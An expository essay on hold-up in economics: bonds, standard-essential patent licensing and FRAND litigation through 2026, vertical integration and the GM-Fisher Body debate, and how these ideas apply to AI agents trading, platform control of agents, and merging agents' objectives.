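Prepaid computing time that only the buyer can use would work as a hostage like the unwanted princess, since losing it would hurt the buyer without enriching the seller. Access to a valuable service could work similarly if a third party could suspend it. Confidential data would be riskier to hand over, because the other side could keep a copy. A copy of the agent's own software would be a poor hostage because the owner would still have the original.

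Software can release a bond when a payment arrives on time, but it cannot easily judge whether a seller did good work or a buyer cooperated in good faith. Letting another model decide might be unreliable. In the board-game experiment by Wyse and colleagues, agreements interpreted by a language model worked worse than automatic ones.

A bond binds only a counterparty willing to post one, and a stranger planning a threat would not post one. Before investing, an agent can insist on a bond from a trading partner and walk away if the partner refuses, but after investing it has little left to bargain with.

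## Patent hold-up and licensing promises in technical standards

A bond reassures a partner the giver already knows, but the owner of a patent used in mobile phones may need to reassure thousands of firms, including some that don't exist yet. These firms all follow the same technical standard, a shared specification such as 5G or Wi-Fi that lets products from different manufacturers work together. A patent is standard-essential if nobody can follow the standard without infringing it.

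### How a standard locks in an industry

Before engineers settle a standard, they can often choose between several ways of doing the same job. Suppose one method is patented and makes each device worth $1 more than a free rival method would. Once the industry adopts it, the chips, base stations and phones in use all depend on it. A manufacturer that switched to the rival method would have to redesign its products, which could no longer communicate with anyone else's. Suppose switching would cost it $15 a device.

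| When the two sides bargain | What a licence is worth to the manufacturer | Royalty with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | $1 | $0.50 |
| After adoption | $1 + $15 | $8 |

The invention is no better than before, so the extra $7.50 comes entirely from the lock-in. Manufacturers that foresee an $8 royalty will choose the free method. Each device will then be worth $1 less, and the patent owner will earn nothing.

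A standard ties every manufacturer to every owner of an essential patent, whereas the printing press tied only one owner to one publisher. A manufacturer can't abandon the standard on its own, because much of the $15 comes from what other firms have built.

### The threat of a sales ban

Lemley and Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, modelled a negotiation over a patent that covers one feature of a complex product. They compared the result with a benchmark royalty:

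benchmark = s × b × v

where s is the probability that a court would find the patent valid and infringed, b the owner's share in bargaining, and v the feature's value per device compared with the next best alternative. The actual royalty can be much higher if the owner can obtain an injunction, a court order that stops the manufacturer from selling the product.

The following figures are invented, but the reasoning is theirs. The feature is worth $1 a device, and the patent holder and manufacturer split gains equally. The manufacturer has already designed its product and could remove the feature for $3 a device. If an injunction takes effect before the feature is removed, the manufacturer also loses $12 a device in sales. The example leaves out legal costs and damages for past use.

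| Chance that the patent holds up in court | Benchmark royalty | Royalty under threat of an immediate ban | Royalty if the court delays the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $1.75 | $1.00 |
| 10% | $0.05 | $0.80 | $0.20 |

In the middle row, a manufacturer that refuses a licence does best to redesign while the case is pending. It spends $3 whatever the court decides and loses the $1 feature half the time, so refusing costs $3.50 on average and the royalty is half of that, $1.75. With the weakest patent, the manufacturer does better to wait for the ruling and accept a 10% chance of losing $16. Its average loss is then $1.60 and the royalty is $0.80, which is 16 times the benchmark, compared with four times for the strongest patent.

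Lemley and Shapiro likewise found the largest overcharges for weak patents on minor features of profitable products. Delaying the ban until the manufacturer has redesigned the product removes the $12 loss, but not the cost of the redesign. If the patent is standard-essential, the manufacturer may be unable to redesign the product and still follow the standard.

Lemley and Shapiro proposed restricting permanent injunctions for patent owners who can claim a reasonable royalty but have lost no profits. Sidak (2008) objected that this would weaken a right patent holders already had by law. John Golden argued that it would distort markets for innovation. In *Reply*, Lemley and Shapiro (2007) answered that hold-up causes the distortion, and that damages should compensate owners for what they have lost.

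The problem grows when many patents cover one product. In this situation, called royalty stacking, each owner sets a royalty without counting the sales that the other owners lose when that royalty raises the product's price. Suppose manufacturers pass all royalties on to buyers and sell 100 million devices, minus one million for each dollar of the total royalty.

| Separate patent owners | Royalty each charges | Total royalty | Devices sold | Owners' combined income |
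|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $50.00 | 50 million | $2.50 billion |
| 2 | $33.33 | $66.67 | 33 million | $2.22 billion |
| 10 | $9.09 | $90.91 | 9 million | $0.83 billion |

Buyers pay more and the patent owners earn less. This happens even without lock-in, but lock-in makes it worse because it lets each owner threaten the whole product. The number of patents can be very large. In 2024, one licensing platform for 5G cars covered about 170,000 patents from roughly 65 owners.

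### Hold-up and hold-out

If hold-up were common, quality-adjusted prices should fall more slowly in industries that rely on standard-essential patents than in similar industries, and innovation in those industries should speed up after court rulings that weaken patent holders. Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015) tested both predictions in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-Up* and found support for neither. The industries that relied on these patents had the fastest falls in quality-adjusted prices in the American economy.

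Defenders of the theory reply that without hold-up, prices might have been even lower and investment even higher. Compass Lexecon (2022), an economic consultancy, describes this reply and how it frustrates critics, since nobody can observe the world without hold-up. The reply is logically sound, because a phone can improve quickly thanks to better chips and still carry excessive royalties. But it makes the theory hard to test, and the price data count against the claim that hold-up has stifled these industries.

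Galetovic and Haber also object that the theory assumes essential patents add little or no value to the markets they help create. In the example above, the owner's benchmark depends only on the $1 advantage over the rival method, however much the finished standard is worth.

Both sides of this debate had outside support. Apple, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and two other technology companies funded Lemley and Shapiro's research. A Hoover Institution working group on intellectual property supported Galetovic and colleagues.

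Patent owners complain of the opposite problem, called hold-out, in which a manufacturer uses the technology while delaying or refusing a licence. The owner has also made an investment it cannot recover, since its research is already paid for and published in the standard. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10 million devices a year and a fair royalty is $0.50 per device. If it pays nothing for ten years and a court orders it to pay for only the last six, it saves $20 million. Even if it must pay for all ten, it has had the use of the money in the meantime. Without interest, legal costs or the risk of an injunction, it would have little reason to sign early.

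A long dispute between Apple and the patent company Optis produced evidence of both problems. The English courts had to work out a fair royalty from licences that each company had agreed with others. According to Comparative Patent Remedies' *The U.K. Supreme Court's Decision in Optis v. Apple* (2026), one of Apple's licences was with Qualcomm, which had Apple "over a barrel" because it refused to supply chips for iPhones that were about to launch. Most of Apple's other licences were unreliable in the opposite direction, because Apple had insisted on negotiating patent by patent and ignoring the value of the standard, which tended to push royalties below a fair level.

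Optis had meanwhile obtained very high rates from small companies it could pressure, and had signed those licences partly to use them as evidence. Google also paid too much, which did not surprise the court, because fighting Optis would have been expensive and Google sold far fewer phones than Apple.

These findings show that hold-up and hold-out both happen in particular negotiations, but not which is more common or how much either reduces investment.

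### A promise to firms not yet known

Standards organisations try to prevent hold-up by asking patent owners for a promise in advance. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which sets mobile phone standards, will include a patented technology only if the owner undertakes to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Tesla, Inc and another v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026) that the FRAND commitment is also meant to reward owners fairly and discourage hold-out.

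The patent owner makes its licensing promise before lock-in and owes it to anyone who later wants to follow the standard. A company founded ten years later can rely on the promise without having negotiated anything, whereas an ordinary contract binds two parties who have chosen each other.

The promise doesn't specify a royalty. In its summary of *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others v Apple Retail UK Limited*, the Supreme Court describes FRAND terms as those that a willing licensor and a willing licensee would agree. The manufacturer in the example might say that willing parties would have agreed on $0.50 before adoption. The owner might answer that they would also have counted the value of the standard itself. The English courts did not allow Apple to exclude that value, so the legally correct royalty need not be $0.50. Two parties who agree that the promise is binding can still disagree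 about the royalty by a factor of ten, and a third party has to set it.

Lerner and Tirole (2015), in *Standard-Essential Patents*, argue that such loose promises invite litigation, and that owners should commit to prices before the organisation chooses its technology. In the example, each owner would announce the highest royalty it would ever charge. The industry could still choose the free rival if the patented method's owner named more than $1, so the owner would stay at or below that price. A royalty of $1 is more than an equal split would give the owner, but far less than $8.

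Few standards organisations require this. Lerner and Tirole point out that patent owners can take their technology elsewhere, so an organisation that insists on price caps may lose good technology to one that doesn't. A sensible price can also be hard to name years before anyone knows what products will use the standard. A cap set too low discourages research, and one set too high gives little protection.

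### Who sets the rate, and when a ban is allowed

The US Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) made injunctions harder to obtain. Until then, a patent owner that won its case could normally expect one. The court held that the owner must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would be inadequate, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction and that the public interest would not suffer. Justice Kennedy added that damages may be enough when the patent covers a small component and the owner is using the threat of an injunction as leverage. An owner that has promised to license everyone for money has particular trouble showing that money is inadequate.

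In *Huawei v. ZTE* (2015), the European Union's highest court held that requesting an injunction could be an abuse of a dominant position, and set out steps that would protect the patent owner from that charge. The owner must tell the manufacturer which patent it is infringing. If the manufacturer says it is willing to take a licence, the owner must make a specific written offer and explain how it calculated the royalty. The manufacturer must reply without delay, and if it rejects the offer, it must promptly make a FRAND counter-offer. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the manufacturer must provide security for its use of the patent. The procedure penalises both hold-up and hold-out, but it doesn't set the royalty rate.

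English courts do set rates, and in *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2020) the UK Supreme Court confirmed that they can set the terms of a worldwide licence, even though they can ban sales only in the United Kingdom. Under the Court of Appeal's decision in *Optis v Apple* (2025), a manufacturer can insist on FRAND terms, but if it declines a FRAND licence, the patent owner can insist on a "FRAND injunction". The manufacturer must then either pay the worldwide rate or leave the UK market.

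Competition law plays a smaller part in America. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), a federal appeals court overturned a ruling against Qualcomm, which would sell chips only to phone makers that had licensed its patents. The court held that Qualcomm had no duty under competition law to license rival chip makers, and that a breach of a FRAND commitment was mainly a matter for contract and patent law.

### The position at the end of 2026

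Courts still disagree about how much a licensee should pay under these promises. In *Optis v Apple*, the trial judge set a lump sum of $56.43 million and the Court of Appeal raised it to $502 million. On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court rejected both figures and sent the case back for another calculation. It also held that the six-year limit on old claims can affect the payment for past sales, a ruling that may make hold-out more attractive.

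If every owner of 4G patents had charged the Court of Appeal's rate, the total would have been about $40 a device, according to Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026). Tunstall, a smaller company that took part in the appeal, complained that such variation made it almost impossible to budget for royalties.

Courts disagreed even more directly in the spring, when English, German and Chinese courts valued the same licence between Samsung and ZTE within two days of each other. According to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026), the London court valued it at $392 million and the Munich court at $640 million. The English judge started from the price of a licence that ZTE had granted Apple in 2020, and adjusted it upwards because ZTE had been inexperienced and under pressure from American sanctions. He disregarded Samsung's licences with three other patent owners, partly because the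 threat of injunctions had probably inflated their prices.

The Munich court didn't have the Apple licence in evidence. It assumed that all cellular patents together should cost 8 per cent of an average device price of $170, and gave ZTE 5.7 per cent of that, or about $0.77 a device. It then took off 30 per cent for Samsung's large volumes and added 10 per cent for its conduct in the negotiations. Further adjustments led to the $640 million. WilmerHale notes that the court cited no evidence for the 8 per cent.

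Such cases run for years, and a manufacturer may need protection in the meantime. English courts have therefore begun to declare what interim licence a willing patent owner would grant until a final decision. In Samsung's dispute with ZTE, the Court of Appeal allowed the interim rate to be adjusted later to match any FRAND ruling, whichever country it came from. Judges have used the mid-point between the two sides' offers as a guide. That gives each side a reason to make an extreme offer, though the later adjustment limits what it can gain.

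In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court also let Tesla challenge the fee charged by Avanci, the 5G licensing platform for cars. The court held that Tesla has a real prospect of showing that patent owners remain bound by their promises when they license through a platform, but it has not found that the fee is too high. In September the Court of Appeal accepted arbitration as a way to settle worldwide terms when the patent owner asks for it, according to WilmerHale's *English Court of Appeal Approves Choice of Arbitration as Global (F)RAND Venue* (2026).

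The European Union has no official rate-setting body. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a register of essential patents and a conciliation procedure that would recommend a rate before the parties could sue, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, has strengthened patent owners' threats because one order can stop sales in up to 18 EU countries. In November 2024 the court granted Panasonic an injunction against the phone maker Oppo, in its first full ruling on a FRAND defence.

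Britain has also kept injunctions. According to C4IP (2026), a group that campaigns for strong patent rights, the government in October 2026 rejected limits on injunctions, a new procedure for setting rates, and compulsory disclosure of patents. Brachmann (2026) reports in *UK Government to Explore 'Court-Anchored' FRAND Determination Proceedings for SEP Infringement Cases* that the government will instead consider a procedure for setting rates that is tied to the courts.

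American policy has shifted in favour of patent owners. The patent office set up a working group on standard-essential patents in December 2025. Fish & Richardson's *USPTO Launches SEP Working Group* explains that the office wants courts to grant preliminary injunctions more readily because, it argues, patents are hard to value and damages hard to calculate. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Backs Limits on Antitrust in Standardized Tech Patent Fights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has told courts that disputes over licensing promises belong in patent and contract law. Mullin (2026), in *The Justice Department Is Helping Patent Owners Dodge Antitrust Scrutiny*, argues that broken promises can harm competition and that competition law should remain available. If both policies succeed, manufacturers in America will face a greater risk of injunctions and lose competition law as a defence.

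### What a similar promise between AI agents would need

Suppose several companies agree on a protocol through which their AI agents order goods and pay each other, and one company holds a patent on a method the protocol uses. Other firms then build their agents around the protocol. A licensing promise from the patent holder would protect these firms only if it came before they built, while they could still choose another method. It would also have to cover agents that don't exist yet and bind anyone who later buys the patent.

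The most important feature for an agent facing a committed demand is an outside body that can set the licence terms. Without one, an agent that weighs only the consequences of its present choice pays $8, because refusing costs $16. If the agent can get a licence through a court or arbitrator for about $0.50, it can refuse the demand and pay that instead. The patent owner then gains little by committing to $8, since the agent no longer needs its consent.

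This protection depends on what it costs to use the outside body. A user will pay up to

r + k/n

for each device, where r is the rate it expects the body to set, k the cost of the proceedings and n the number of devices. With r at $0.50 and k at $5 million, a firm selling 100 million devices would pay no more than $0.55. A firm selling one million would pay up to $5.50. Optis's small licensees were in the second position. If software made these proceedings cheap, it could help small users more than a stricter promise would.

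The promise should also name one body in advance to rule on disputes. Otherwise an owner can go to court in Munich and a user can go to court in London, and each can use a favourable ruling as leverage. The chosen body needs access to all the relevant licences and records, which the Munich court did not have. To prevent hold-out, users should pay a provisional royalty into escrow from the start and settle the difference after the ruling. If the owner could be persuaded to announce a price cap before adoption, the body would have much less to decide.

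ETSI can obtain licensing promises because it can leave a technology out of the standard. A group of companies designing a protocol for agents would have the same power until it chose which technologies to include. A single company whose private interface has become the usual way for agents to trade needs no such group's approval, and by the time others ask it for a promise, they may already depend on the interface.

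## Vertical integration and ownership of assets

A licensing promise limits what the owner of an asset may demand but does not change who owns it. A firm that fears hold-up can instead buy the asset. Economists call a firm's takeover of its supplier or customer vertical integration, and they cite preventing hold-up as one of the main reasons for it.

### A power station beside a coal mine

Hart explains the idea with a power company that builds a station next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The station needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the contract cannot cover them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from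 elsewhere would cost the power company even more. A company that foresees this may build its station at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport.

The mine owner's power comes from the right to choose which coal to dig. This is a residual control right, the right to decide how to use an asset when the contract doesn't specify. Hart and Sanford Grossman proposed that owning an asset means holding these rights. If the station's owner buys the mine before building, it is safe to build next door, because the owner can order the mine's manager to dig low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses.

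But the purchase exposes the mine's manager to hold-up. Suppose she used to own the mine, now works for the station, and has an idea for running the mine more cheaply. As the owner, she could have carried it out and kept the savings, but now she needs permission, which the station can withhold until she gives up part of the gain. She therefore has less reason to look for improvements.

Ownership matters less for investments that a contract can specify. The mine could pay the station in advance to build next door, which would compensate the station for the later hold-up. But a contract could not so easily require the station to install a boiler that burns this mine's coal efficiently, or the manager to have good ideas.

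### Which investor should own the assets

Grossman and Hart's 1986 model compares patterns of ownership. In a simplified version, the station and the mine's manager both invest and then bargain over whatever the contract left open. They always reach an efficient agreement and split the gain from it equally, so the only losses come from investing too little.

Ownership determines what each investor could get if the talks failed. Let d be the fraction of its investment's value that an investor could still obtain in that case. The investor keeps this fraction and half of the rest, so its bargaining share is

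θ = d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2

Suppose d is 0.8 for an investor that owns both the station and the mine, 0.4 for one that owns only its own asset, and zero for one that owns neither. Their bargaining shares are then 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. In the earlier example with v = 20√i, the loss from underinvestment was 100(1 − θ)², which gives losses of 1, 9 and 25. These losses are four times as large for an investment four times as important.

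| Ownership | Loss if both investments matter equally | Loss if the station's matters four times as much | Loss if the manager's matters four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owns its own asset | 18 | 45 | 45 |
| The station owns both | 26 | 29 | 101 |
| The manager owns both | 26 | 101 | 29 |

With these figures, the station should buy the mine only if the station's investment matters more than twice as much as the manager's. In the opposite case, the manager should own the power station. Some loss remains, as it does with any division of bargaining power between two investors.

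Buying the mine helps the station only if it can replace the manager. If nobody else can do her job, she can demand a huge rise in salary for supplying low-ash coal, and the station has to negotiate with her as before. The station's d stays at 0.4 after the purchase, while hers falls to zero. If the station's investment matters four times as much, the purchase then raises the loss from 45 to 61 instead of lowering it to 29. In a 1990 extension of the model, Hart and John Moore concluded that indispensable people should own the assets they work with.

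### Haggling inside the firm

Grossman and Hart assumed that bargaining goes smoothly once both sides have invested. Most of Williamson's work concerns cases where it does not, and the parties waste time and lose deals by haggling. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, explains why Williamson expected a merger to help. Courts hear disputes between two companies over price or the location of a plant, but generally refuse to hear the same disputes between two divisions of one company. Head office therefore makes the final decision, though in Williamson's account this arrangement brings bureaucracy.

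The two theories give different advice about whether to merge. If bargaining is smooth, the decision depends on whose investment matters more. If bargaining is costly, it depends on how often the parties would have to bargain and how much they would lose when talks failed.

Ellingsen and Miettinen attribute the cost of haggling to the parties' attempts to commit themselves. In their earlier model, the deal fails whenever both sides succeed in doing so. In their January 2026 paper, this happens inside firms as well as between them, so they can explain why firms stay separate without an additional cost of bureaucracy.

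In the new model, a buyer needs a supplier with a specialised asset. The asset can make either a part tailored to the buyer or a standard part that the supplier sells to others. Demand determines which part is worth more, and nobody knows demand until the supplier has bought the asset. Whoever controls the asset can make its preferred part without the other side's agreement, so the two sides have to bargain only if the other part turns out to be worth more. A buyer that has taken over the supplier therefore bargains when the standard part is worth more, and an independent supplier bargains when the tailored part is worth more.

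The buyer can also pay two independent suppliers to set up. As in the earlier model, competition keeps them from attempting commitments, so no deals fail. But the second asset may not earn back its cost.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's example, with the figures taken as millions of dollars, the standard part is worth $2 million, and the tailored part is worth $4 million if demand is high and $1 million if it is low. One negotiation in five fails. Suppose the asset costs $2.1 million.

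| Chance of high demand | Loss if the buyer takes over the supplier | Loss with one independent supplier | Loss with two independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| 40% | $120,000 | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| 90% | $20,000 | $360,000 | $100,000 |

For example, with a 40 per cent chance of high demand, the buyer and a single independent supplier have to bargain over a $2 million gain 40 per cent of the time. One in five of these talks fails, so the average loss is $160,000. The loss with two suppliers is the same in every row, because the second asset costs $2.1 million and earns $2 million from the standard part.

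The buyer should take over the supplier when its own part is likely to be the better one, and otherwise leave the supplier independent. Paying for two suppliers makes sense when the outcome is uncertain and a second asset wastes little. If the asset cost less than $2 million, suppliers would set up without help and the buyer could choose among them.

A buyer may also pay for a second supplier even when this wastes money overall. If the asset costs $2.05 million and the chance of high demand is 10 per cent, the second asset wastes $50,000, while bargaining with a single supplier would lose only $40,000. If the single supplier would pay nothing in advance for the contract, the buyer still does better with two suppliers, because competition gives it the whole gain from trade. It expects a profit of $100,000 with two suppliers and $80,000 with one.

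In this model, ownership defeats a committed demand because the owner doesn't need the other side's consent. A division gains nothing by binding itself to refuse to make the tailored part, because head office can order it to make the part anyway. But head office can use the same tactic against the division. If the standard part is worth more, head office can commit to permitting it only in return for nearly all of the gain.

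Dividing control between the buyer and the supplier makes matters worse. If the buyer owned the machines but could not direct the supplier's work, the two would have to bargain whatever the demand, and all production would stop if they failed to agree.

The argument for independence assumes that a supplier cannot sell its future profits from the standard part in advance. If it could, a buyer that took over the supplier would collect the profit from either part and choose the better one without bargaining, so every such buyer and supplier would gain by merging. Ellingsen and Miettinen acknowledge that real suppliers can sell some of these profits. They leave out trust and private information.

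### General Motors and Fisher Body

The standard example of a merger to end hold-up is General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 GM agreed to buy almost all its bodies from Fisher for ten years, at Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6 per cent to cover capital and overheads. GM also paid $27.6 million for 60 per cent of Fisher's shares. The shares went into a five-year trust, which could vote them only if all four trustees agreed, and one trustee was Fred Fisher, one of the brothers who ran the company. GM therefore owned most of Fisher without controlling it. In 1926 it bought the other 40 per cent.

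According to the 1978 printing-press article and later work by Benjamin Klein, Fisher exploited the price formula when demand for closed cars rose sharply. Every extra $100 it spent on labour raised its price by $117.60, so it used too much labour. It also refused to build its plants near GM's.

Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, called this story factually incorrect and found no evidence of a hold-up. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, described the relationship before the merger as one of trust. Brooks reports that everyone, including Klein, now agrees that Fisher did not put its plants in the wrong places. Brooks also finds no evidence that Fisher deliberately used inefficient methods.

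Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, offered a different account, in which the contract worked well until 1924. Of the 14 plants Fisher added in that period, 12 were near GM's. GM's output rose by 42 per cent in 1925 and 48 per cent in 1926, while buyers switched from open cars to closed ones. GM wanted Fisher to make Buick bodies beside the Buick factory in Flint. Fisher kept making them in Detroit, 57 miles away, and could add 17.6 per cent to the extra shipping and labour costs. Alfred Sloan, who ran GM, testified decades later that buying the rest of Fisher had been "a must".

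Rapid growth also made the price formula too generous. Suppose the 17.6 per cent surcharge exactly covers the cost of Fisher's machinery at one level of output. If Fisher then makes twice as many bodies on the same machinery, half of the surcharge becomes extra profit.

Fisher had ordinary reasons to hesitate about building a plant in Flint. Its Detroit plant also supplied Chrysler, but a Flint plant would have been useful mainly to GM. The contract had about four years left, after which GM could have held up Fisher. Klein accepts that this reluctance was reasonable, but argues that Fisher used GM's obligation to keep buying as leverage for a large payment. Coase regarded the episode as a normal business dispute.

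Klein later identified an earlier hold-up, in 1922, when GM asked for smaller plants next to its own assembly plants, a request the contract did not cover. GM paid for about half of the new investment, while the price formula stayed the same. In *Asset specificity and holdups*, Klein concludes that the exclusive contract, written to protect Fisher from GM, had allowed Fisher to hold up GM. Brooks objects that the contract did not say who should pay for such plants, and that it allowed GM to order bodies elsewhere if Fisher could not meet its needs. On this reading, sharing the cost may have been a fair compromise.

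Freeland argues that the hold-up came after the merger. GM had invested in Fisher mainly to gain the Fisher brothers' expertise, and it bought the remaining shares because it feared the brothers would leave and because new plants were hard to finance. Once the brothers were GM employees, they used their expertise to extract more from the company. In 1934 William du Pont described their threat to leave together as "almost a hold up". Like Hart's indispensable manager, the brothers had knowledge that GM could not acquire by owning the factories.

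The merger also fits more than one theory. Ellingsen and Miettinen suggest that GM's demand had grown so much that a new body plant would almost always be most valuable beside one of GM's own plants, so GM needed control. Roider's *Fisher Body revisited* (2006) explains the same events with an extended property-rights model, in which the growth in demand is again decisive. Coase and Klein disagreed mainly about how often hold-up leads firms to merge, and Brooks points out that settling what happened in this case would not answer that question.

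### How often specific assets lead to mergers

Coase had considered the hold-up explanation in 1932 but gave it up after American businessmen told him that contracts could deal with the risk. For example, a customer could buy the special equipment itself and leave it in the supplier's factory. A. O. Smith, which made car frames in Milwaukee, had GM as its main customer and used much equipment specific to GM's cars, yet the two companies worked together for decades without merging. GM also used the arrangement the businessmen had described in its dealings with Fisher, since Klein later acknowledged that GM owned the tools and dies for its own bodies.

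Larger studies nevertheless find that integration is more common when assets are more specific. Ellingsen and Miettinen cite surveys of this evidence by Scott Masten in 2002 and by Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade in 2007. In an early study from 1982, Kirk Monteverde and David Teece examined 133 car components at GM and Ford. The companies were more likely to make a component themselves if it took more engineering effort to develop, which Monteverde and Teece used as a measure of specialised know-how. The economist Michael Whinston called this body of evidence "one of the great success stories" of research on industries.

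The correlation does not show whether integration helps by encouraging investment or by avoiding haggling. Most studies also measure specificity by technology. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model predicts that rising demand for the buyer's product causes integration, but they know of no comparable research on this prediction.

Hart cites studies of American trucking by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard to support the view that ownership affects investments a contract cannot cover. On-board computers let trucking companies see how drivers treated their trucks. As companies adopted the computers, fewer drivers owned the trucks they drove. This fits the theory, because a driver who owns the truck has a reason to look after it, and ownership matters less once a company can check how the truck is treated.

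Other evidence suggests that many firms integrate for reasons other than hold-up. Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson studied American plants that could have supplied another part of their own firm, and reported in 2014 that about half shipped nothing to it. A firm is unlikely to own such a plant because it fears hold-up over supplies. The three economists proposed that firms integrate to share intangible inputs, such as good management.

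### Who controls an AI agent in a user's account

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply the property-rights model to AI agents that act inside a person's account on an online platform, for example by comparing products and placing orders. The person is already allowed to do these things by hand, but it is an open question who decides whether software may do them instead.

If the platform decides whether an agent can use its site, it can hold up the user and the agent's developer by blocking the agent after they have set it up for the site. Both therefore invest less. If the user decides, this danger is smaller, but the developer may neglect risks to others, such as fraud or the exposure of private messages.

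Zhang and Xu propose a third rule, under which a platform could not exclude an agent merely for being automated if the agent met a standard for security, user consent and record-keeping. The platform could still refuse agents that did not meet the standard. Control would depend on a measurable condition, as it does in some venture capital contracts Hart describes, where investors gain control of the board if the company's earnings fall below a set level.

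| Rule | Developer's investment | Welfare lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Platform decides | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User decides | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Agent must meet a standard | 1.96 | 9.5% |
| Ideal | 1.89 | 0% |

These results come from illustrative figures and do not describe any real platform. Moving control to the user barely changes the developer's investment, partly because Zhang and Xu assume that an agent achieves much less without the platform's cooperation. Most of the improvement comes from making the developer invest more to gain access. The best standard requires more investment than the developer would willingly make, so it might need a subsidy or lower access fees. Zhang and Xu also warn that a standard could become a barrier to entry if the platform controlled it without outside review.

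A company that owns both its AI agent and the model behind it can copy the agent and change its instructions, and the agent cannot take its knowledge to a rival. GM lacked this advantage with the Fisher brothers. But many companies rent their models. If a buyer takes over a supplier that rents its model, the model's developer can still raise the price or withdraw access.

The purchase, like a bond, has to come before the investment, because a later price would include a payment for the seller's power to hold up the buyer. In his 2000 article, Klein thought GM had paid Fisher for this power when it bought the last 40 per cent of the company, but he later concluded that the terms gave Fisher no continuing return from its past hold-up.

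Two agents with the same owner may still have different goals. If one company owns the station and the mine but orders each division's agent to maximise that division's profit, the agents may haggle over ash content as two separate firms would. The company can end the dispute by ordering low-ash coal, or avoid it by giving both agents the same objective.

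## Merging the objectives of AI agents

Giving two agents the same objective is simple when one company owns both, but agents with different owners would have to agree on an objective. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared two AI systems that want to cooperate to two companies that want to do the same. The companies can trade, but they lose money on bargaining, enforcing contracts, and deals they miss because one side knows more than the other. They can instead merge, which avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when people work for a firm whose goals they don't share. For example, the Fisher brothers still had their own aims after GM bought their company.

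Dai, a computer engineer, thought AIs had a better way to merge. They could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and physical assets. The new AI would have no staff with goals of their own to supervise. Each original AI would only have to verify once, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed objective. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

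In the adaptation game, a merged agent that pursued the two companies' combined profit would spend the $8,000, because adapting the unit adds $12,000 of value. It would not need a price, an option or a ban on renegotiation.

AIs that cannot build a successor might instead rewrite themselves to share one goal, with a trusted third party checking that they did. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might keep merging until only one was left. But AIs that could only rewrite themselves might stop at two groups, since no third party would be left to check the last agreement.

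### What the merged agent maximises

If the parents' utilities are U₁ and U₂, the new agent maximises

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

where w is the first parent's weight, between 0 and 1. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this form. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives one side more without giving the other less. Harsanyi showed that if both sides have the same beliefs, any such policy maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights.

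Plotting the pair of expected utilities that each policy would give the two parents shows why. The new agent can choose between two policies at random, so it can reach any point on the straight line between them, and the region of achievable points is therefore convex. At any point on the region's outer edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

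The theorem doesn't say which weights to choose. Suppose two agents share 100 units and each has logarithmic utility, so that doubling its units always adds the same amount of utility. If the first gets x units, the merged agent maximises

w ln x + (1 − w) ln(100 − x)

This is highest when w/x = (1 − w)/(100 − x), which gives x = 100w. A weight of 0.6 therefore gives the first agent 60 units.

A weight has no definite meaning until the two sides agree on how to scale their utilities. Writing the first agent's utility as 2 ln x instead of ln x doesn't change its preferences, but with equal weights it would raise that agent's share from 50 units to about 67.

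The result also depends on the shape of the utilities. In a passage quoted in *values handshakes*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks merging into one that makes the two in a 60-40 mix. If each parent cared only about the number of its objects and valued each additional one equally, and both objects took the same resources to make, an AI that weighted the parents' utilities at 0.6 and 0.4 would make only paperclips. The parents could get the mix by using equal weights, which would leave the new AI indifferent between all mixes, and adding a rule that settles ties at 60-40.

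### When the two sides disagree about the future

Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that fixed weights can fail if the parents have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

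If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person every time.

The robot must instead multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot later saw. If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 and halving it scores 20, so the robot gives it all to Alice. In a footnote, Dai had proposed averaging the parents' beliefs as well as their goals. With equal weights, a robot that did this would halve the cake, which both owners expect to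 be worse than adjusting the weights.

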